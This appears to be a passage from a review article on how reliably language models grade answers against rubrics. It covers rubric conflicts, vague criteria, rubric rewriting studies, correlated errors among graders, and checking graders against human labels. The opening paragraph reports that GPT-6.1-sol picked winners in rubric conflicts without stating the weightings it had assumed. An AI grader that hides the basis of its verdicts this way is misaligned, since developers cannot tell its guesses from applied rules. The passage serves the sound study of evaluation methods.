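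Turning on reasoning almost eliminated the problem. In a related test with three models, only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts broke the rule. However, reasoning was not enough when the rubric did not say how to handle conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, given the full text of the answers, picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it did not state what it had assumed about the criteria's relative importance. A developer who saw only the verdicts could not tell this gap-filling from applying a rule.

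Vague words leave similar gaps. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". People from different political traditions understand such terms differently, but the grader has to settle on one meaning to give a score.

### Editing the rubric for the grader

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes to a rubric bring model graders' judgments closer to people's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both far behind current models, scored school essays and judged whether answers followed instructions. They received the criteria either all in one call or in separate calls. A third version used separate calls and added three examples of high, medium and low quality, along with context where available.

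The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same items. It is 1 if they always agree on which of two items is better and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. These are some of the results:

| Task and grader | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
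| Word choice in one set of essays, Llama | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Following instructions, Llama | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Using a separate call for each criterion made the most difference for instruction following, where graders given all the criteria at once leaned heavily towards "yes". Examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every essay criterion but helped Llama less reliably.

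More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement. On an essay task with a complicated rubric for the overall score, GPT-4o usually agreed with people more on separate criteria than on the overall score. On two tasks with simpler rubrics, it usually agreed with them more on the overall score. This comparison covers only three essay tasks, which also differed in other ways.

Only the model graders received the edited rubrics. The human scores came from existing datasets whose raters had used the original versions, so the study does not show how people would respond to the edits. The essay examples also included human raters' scores, which may have taught the models those raters' habits as well as the meaning of the rubric.

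### Rewriting the clauses that graders dispute

Disagreement among graders might reveal which parts of a rubric are unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to find and rewrite those parts without any human labels:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five graders from three companies apply each clause to a sample of items.
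3. The editor rewrites the clauses on which the graders disagree most, up to five for each quality the rubric measures and never more than half of them. It sees the disputed items and the graders' reasons.
4. If the sample has items that all five graders passed and others that all five failed, up to two pairs of these become examples.

Han and Kim tried this on news summaries (SummEval), medical answers (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogue (USR), and compared the results with existing human labels. As a control, they had the editor rewrite the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. The evaluation took 129,770 requests to the graders. They decided beforehand to count a change in the graders' agreement as an effect only if Krippendorff's alpha changed by at least 0.05 and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

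| Dataset | Graders' alpha with the original rubric | Change in alpha after rewriting | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR | 0.659 | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its values can't be compared across rows. On SummEval, the rewritten rubric made the graders agree more with each other (confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092) but had no detectable effect on their agreement with experts (−0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.074 more than rewriting random ones, so using the graders' disagreements to choose which clauses to change worked if the goal was consensus.

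The results on the other two datasets did not meet the standard for an effect. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell, but the fall was not statistically significant after correction for the nine main comparisons. On all three datasets, rewriting disputed clauses left the graders slightly further from people's judgments than rewriting random clauses did, though chance could explain each difference.

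Han and Kim point out that the editor had no way of knowing how the human annotators had understood an ambiguous clause. It could pick a wrong reading that all the graders then followed. For example, a sentence calling a missing citation a minor fault would probably make graders of the Thai bar examination agree with each other, even if the Bar Council disagreed with it. Han and Kim suggest using graders' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

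The study does not rule out a small improvement in agreement with people. On HealthBench, the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the test items. Three of the five graders belonged to the same model family as the editor, so its edits may have used wording that those three interpret the same way.

In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 also made a plain mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. The model correctly explained that a reply made up of questions did not meet this criterion, then recorded the criterion as met. A person who did this would have slipped or misread the form, and a clearer answer format might prevent the mistake.

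### Graders that make the same mistakes

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) expected two very different kinds of grader to do so. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, while ordinary language models can reason before they answer. The researchers gave both kinds the same criteria for 5,003 judgements from seven public benchmarks.

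They then took the 84 mistakes that a decision model called Jev had been most confident about, 12 from each of seven sets of items with graded scales. Three language models from different companies each judged the same cases, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%, although on one set of essays its mistakes were repeated no more often than expected.

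More expensive language models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes. Taking the median verdict of several graders was never clearly better than using the most accurate grader alone. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining graders moved the scores towards what the graders had in common, not towards human scores.

When models make the same mistake, comparing their labels doesn't reveal it, because their agreement makes the wrong label look reliable. The same problem occurs with a team of tone annotators.

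Models may share errors because they learned from similar data or from each other. The Decider's published training code, for instance, labels artificial examples with a model closely related to one of the three language models. Most developers disclose too little about their training data for a project to choose graders that were trained independently.

Disagreement between graders is still informative. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that when two model graders disagreed about whether an answer was correct, people disagreed on 27% of those cases, 8.4 times as often as when the graders agreed. But the graders shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. A project that sent only disputed answers for human review would have missed all of these.

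### Checking graders against human labels

Developers usually check a model grader by comparing it with human labels. If the annotators judged by tone instead of the rubric, a grader that also judges by tone would match their labels better than one that follows the rubric, so the developer would choose it. Adjusting a grader's prompt until it matched those labels would also make it judge by tone.

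Rao and Callison-Burch found signs of this problem in public benchmarks. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot replies, correctness scores correlated at 0.94 with overall helpfulness scores. The annotators may have scored their general impression under both headings. In another dataset, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer matched 68.1% of the human labels, and no grader did significantly better.

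Some of the mistakes that graders share may therefore be correct applications of the written criteria. Human raters placed 36.3% of scores for learners' essays in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each placed at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch think the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The models might instead share a bias against high scores.

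A grader can also apply a rule perfectly and still disagree with a person because the two score the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues studied a dataset in which four people compared answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then gave an overall preference. When they applied one fixed rule to each person's own scores, the result differed from that person's overall preference in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The result differed in 28.8% when they applied the rule to the average scores of the other three people instead. The 0.6% may be so low partly because of a halo effect.

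Raw agreement also makes model graders look better than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model graders and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

Conflict items, including answers rewritten in a different tone, are a better test for both models and people. Running many of these tests on models is cheap, since Han and Kim's entire evaluation cost about $237.
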